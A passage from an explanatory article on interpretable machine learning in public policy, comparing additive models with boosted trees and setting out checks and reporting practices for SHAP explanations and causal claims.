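| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |

So Rudin's claim holds up well against random forests and less well against boosted trees. But the margin of a win can be very small. According to the same table, using the best method for each dataset would have cut LightGBM's error by 17.1% on average and the EBM's by 20.6%, so the EBM's error is very roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's.

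As the top row shows, pretrained models, which have learned from many other tables, now lead the ranking by a wide margin. This weakens the argument for keeping a tree ensemble for accuracy alone. An analyst who chooses boosted trees over pretrained models has already given up some accuracy for other advantages.

Other comparisons also suggest that readable models sacrifice a modest amount of accuracy, which varies between datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared only readable models, on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders for numerical outcomes, but no method led consistently for yes/no outcomes, so an analyst predicting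 a yes/no outcome should try several methods.

TabArena uses only datasets that suit a random split into training and test data. Policy models often have to predict for a later year or a new place, where additive models may lose less accuracy. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut regions out of the training data and tested models on the missing cases. Their additive model with pair terms lost less accuracy than LightGBM in 18 of 22 datasets, with a median advantage of about 0.12 in R². The average advantage was twice as large, mainly because LightGBM did extremely badly on two datasets. They deliberately chose difficult gaps. Their model also uses smooth curves, so an EBM, which is built from trees, might not do as well.

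An agency can choose between a readable model and a tree ensemble by fitting both to its own data and testing them in the way it will use them. Han's broadband study compared boosted trees only with linear models, so it does not show how much the trees would improve on a good additive model.

### Misreading, lower stakes and causation

Readers can also misunderstand a readable model. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists read additive models more accurately than SHAP plots but still made many mistakes. Koike argues that EBM curves are often too jagged to interpret or to check against what experts know. An EBM can also have too many plots. By default, the software adds five pair terms per feature, so a model with 20 features would have 20 curves and 100 pair plots. Koike's model allows only 15 plots, each with a single smooth peak or valley. It was much easier to inspect,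 but its error on California house prices was 27% higher than the EBM's.

The analyst therefore needs to limit the model's complexity in advance, for example to ten curves and three pair plots. Unlike SHAP, those plots let a careful reader find out exactly what the model does. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. A jobseeker who disputes a curve in an additive model is disputing part of the model's calculation.

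Another reply is that many policy uses have lower stakes than bail. Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions, and Han considers Shapley values good enough for screening thousands of neighbourhoods. If officials use the ranking only to decide where to look first, a wrong entry wastes a visit. The stakes are higher if the ranking determines where money goes. The purpose matters too. An office that only wants to find the places with the greatest need can use the more accurate model and may need no explanation. But Han wants to know which obstacles each place faces, and a readable model helps more with that than a few points of accuracy.

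A readable model avoids the risk that a separate explanation will misdescribe it, but its terms still may not show causal effects. The four-cell model is readable, yet its address term does not show what a move would do when poor health explains the whole difference between town and countryside. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes another readable model, similarly warns that its rules may reflect bias or sampling patterns and are not causal thresholds. Correlated features also remain a problem. If the data contain two identical columns for schooling, the model can divide the schooling effect between their curves in any proportion without changing its predictions.

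### Checks for analysts who keep the ensemble

Several checks can reveal known faults in an explanation of a tree ensemble. None of them tests whether a relationship is causal.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Group correlated features | A low ranking caused by dividing credit among near-copies | Which feature in the group matters |
| Refit with other seeds and resampled data | Rankings that depend on chance | An error that every refit repeats |
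| Refit with other feature sets | Features that can replace each other | A feature that stands in for something missing from the data |
| Draw accumulated local effects plots | Patterns that come from impossible cases | Opposite effects that cancel out |
| Report interactions separately | Effects confined to some groups | Interactions among three or more features |

The analyst should choose the feature groups before seeing the results and treat each group as a single feature in the Shapley calculation. In the earlier example, a duplicate schooling column moved address into first place. Grouping the two schooling columns puts schooling first again, with 11.5 points against 9.5 for address.

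**Refitting.** To check whether an explanation is stable, the analyst should refit the model several times, each time on a new sample of cases drawn with replacement. Changing only the random seed is informative only if training uses randomness. With XGBoost's default settings, every tree uses all the rows and features, so a new seed usually changes nothing and the explanation looks more stable than it is. If the top two features keep their order in all 20 refits, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The analyst should also refit the model without each important feature in turn. If accuracy hardly changes and another feature gains the importance the dropped one had, the analyst cannot tell from the data which of the two matters.

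**Accumulated local effects.** This plot resembles a partial dependence curve but avoids most impossible cases. To draw one for age, the analyst:

1. divides the ages into narrow bins;
2. predicts for each person in a bin twice, once at the bin's lowest age and once at its highest, with the other features unchanged;
3. averages the differences within each bin;
4. adds up these averages from the youngest bin to the oldest.

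Suppose that jobseekers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and that everyone's years of work experience equal their age minus 20. The model predicts a 10% risk for every real person, but it would predict 50% for anyone under 30 with more than 20 years of experience. Partial dependence sets everyone's age to 25, which gives half of them an impossible combination of age and experience and raises the average prediction to 30%. At age 45 the average is 10%, so the curve shows a 20-point fall that applies to no real person. For a 28-year-old with eight years of experience, the accumulated local effects plot compares the predictions at ages 25 and 30. Both are 10%, and the plot is correctly flat.

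The plot adds up small changes calculated from different people, so the total change from 20 to 60 may not describe any one person. It also requires a feature with ordered values and enough cases in every bin.

**Interactions.** In the earlier tree, address matters only for people without low schooling, but the SHAP dependence plot also showed an effect for people with low schooling. Reporting the interaction separately corrects this. The average difference is 20 points, and the interaction adds 20 for people without low schooling and subtracts 20 for people with it, which gives the correct differences of 40 and 0.

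### What a report should disclose

Readers of a SHAP chart need to know how the analyst produced it. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers the model and its output, the features, the comparison data, the value function, the sampling method, the axioms that hold, the approximation error, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known faults that may apply.

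A policy report can fit the most important points into a short table. The entries here are for an invented employment office, and the last row is an addition to the checklist:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Value function | Marginal, which the software calls "interventional" |
| Background data | 1,000 jobseekers drawn at random from all regions; baseline prediction 29% |
| Output scale | Percentage points of predicted risk, not log odds |
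| Software settings | Package and version, the setting for unknown features, and any limit on background cases |
| Stability | The address value ranged from 6 to 10 points over 20 refits on resampled data |
| Kind of claim | How the model uses addresses, not what a move would change |

For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal values by default and discussing conditional values when features are closely related. Their sample entry for a credit model overstates its precision by listing "no sampling error" alongside 1,000 reference cases. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 cases, but another 1,000 would give slightly different values.

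The entry on stability should cover model training as well as the SHAP calculation. Sarpong and Commey treat uncertainty from training as an open problem, but repeatedly refitting the model gives at least a rough range. The analyst can also use one of their suggested sanity checks, which is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases, retrain the model and redraw the SHAP chart. Any bars in the new chart show how large an attribution can be when there is no real pattern to find.

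### One sentence, three claims

Policy reports often contain sentences such as "A rural address is a key driver of long-term unemployment, so relocation grants would reduce it." The table rewrites this one as three separate claims, using the figures from the example in which poor health explains the whole difference between town and countryside:

| Claim about | Rewritten sentence | Evidence it needs |
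|---|---|---|
| The model | "Changing the address in the model's input from town to rural raises the predicted risk by 10 or 20 points, depending on schooling." | Predictions for the same cases with the address changed |
| The data | "Among jobseekers with equal schooling, those in the countryside became long-term unemployed more often, by 10 or 20 points." | Actual outcomes in data not used to find the pattern, with margins of error and enough cases in each group |
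| A policy effect | "Relocation grants would lower the risk of long-term unemployment among rural jobseekers." | A randomised trial of the grants, or a method such as double machine learning with data on health and every other confounder |

In this example, the first two sentences are true and the third is false. A SHAP chart is not sufficient evidence for any of them. Even checking the claim about the model requires running the model again with a different address.

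The report also has to specify which policy its claim is about. A trial that offers moving grants by lottery measures the effect of the offer, including on people who decline it. The effect of moving could be quite different, but a ministry deciding whether to fund the grants mainly needs to know the effect of the offer.
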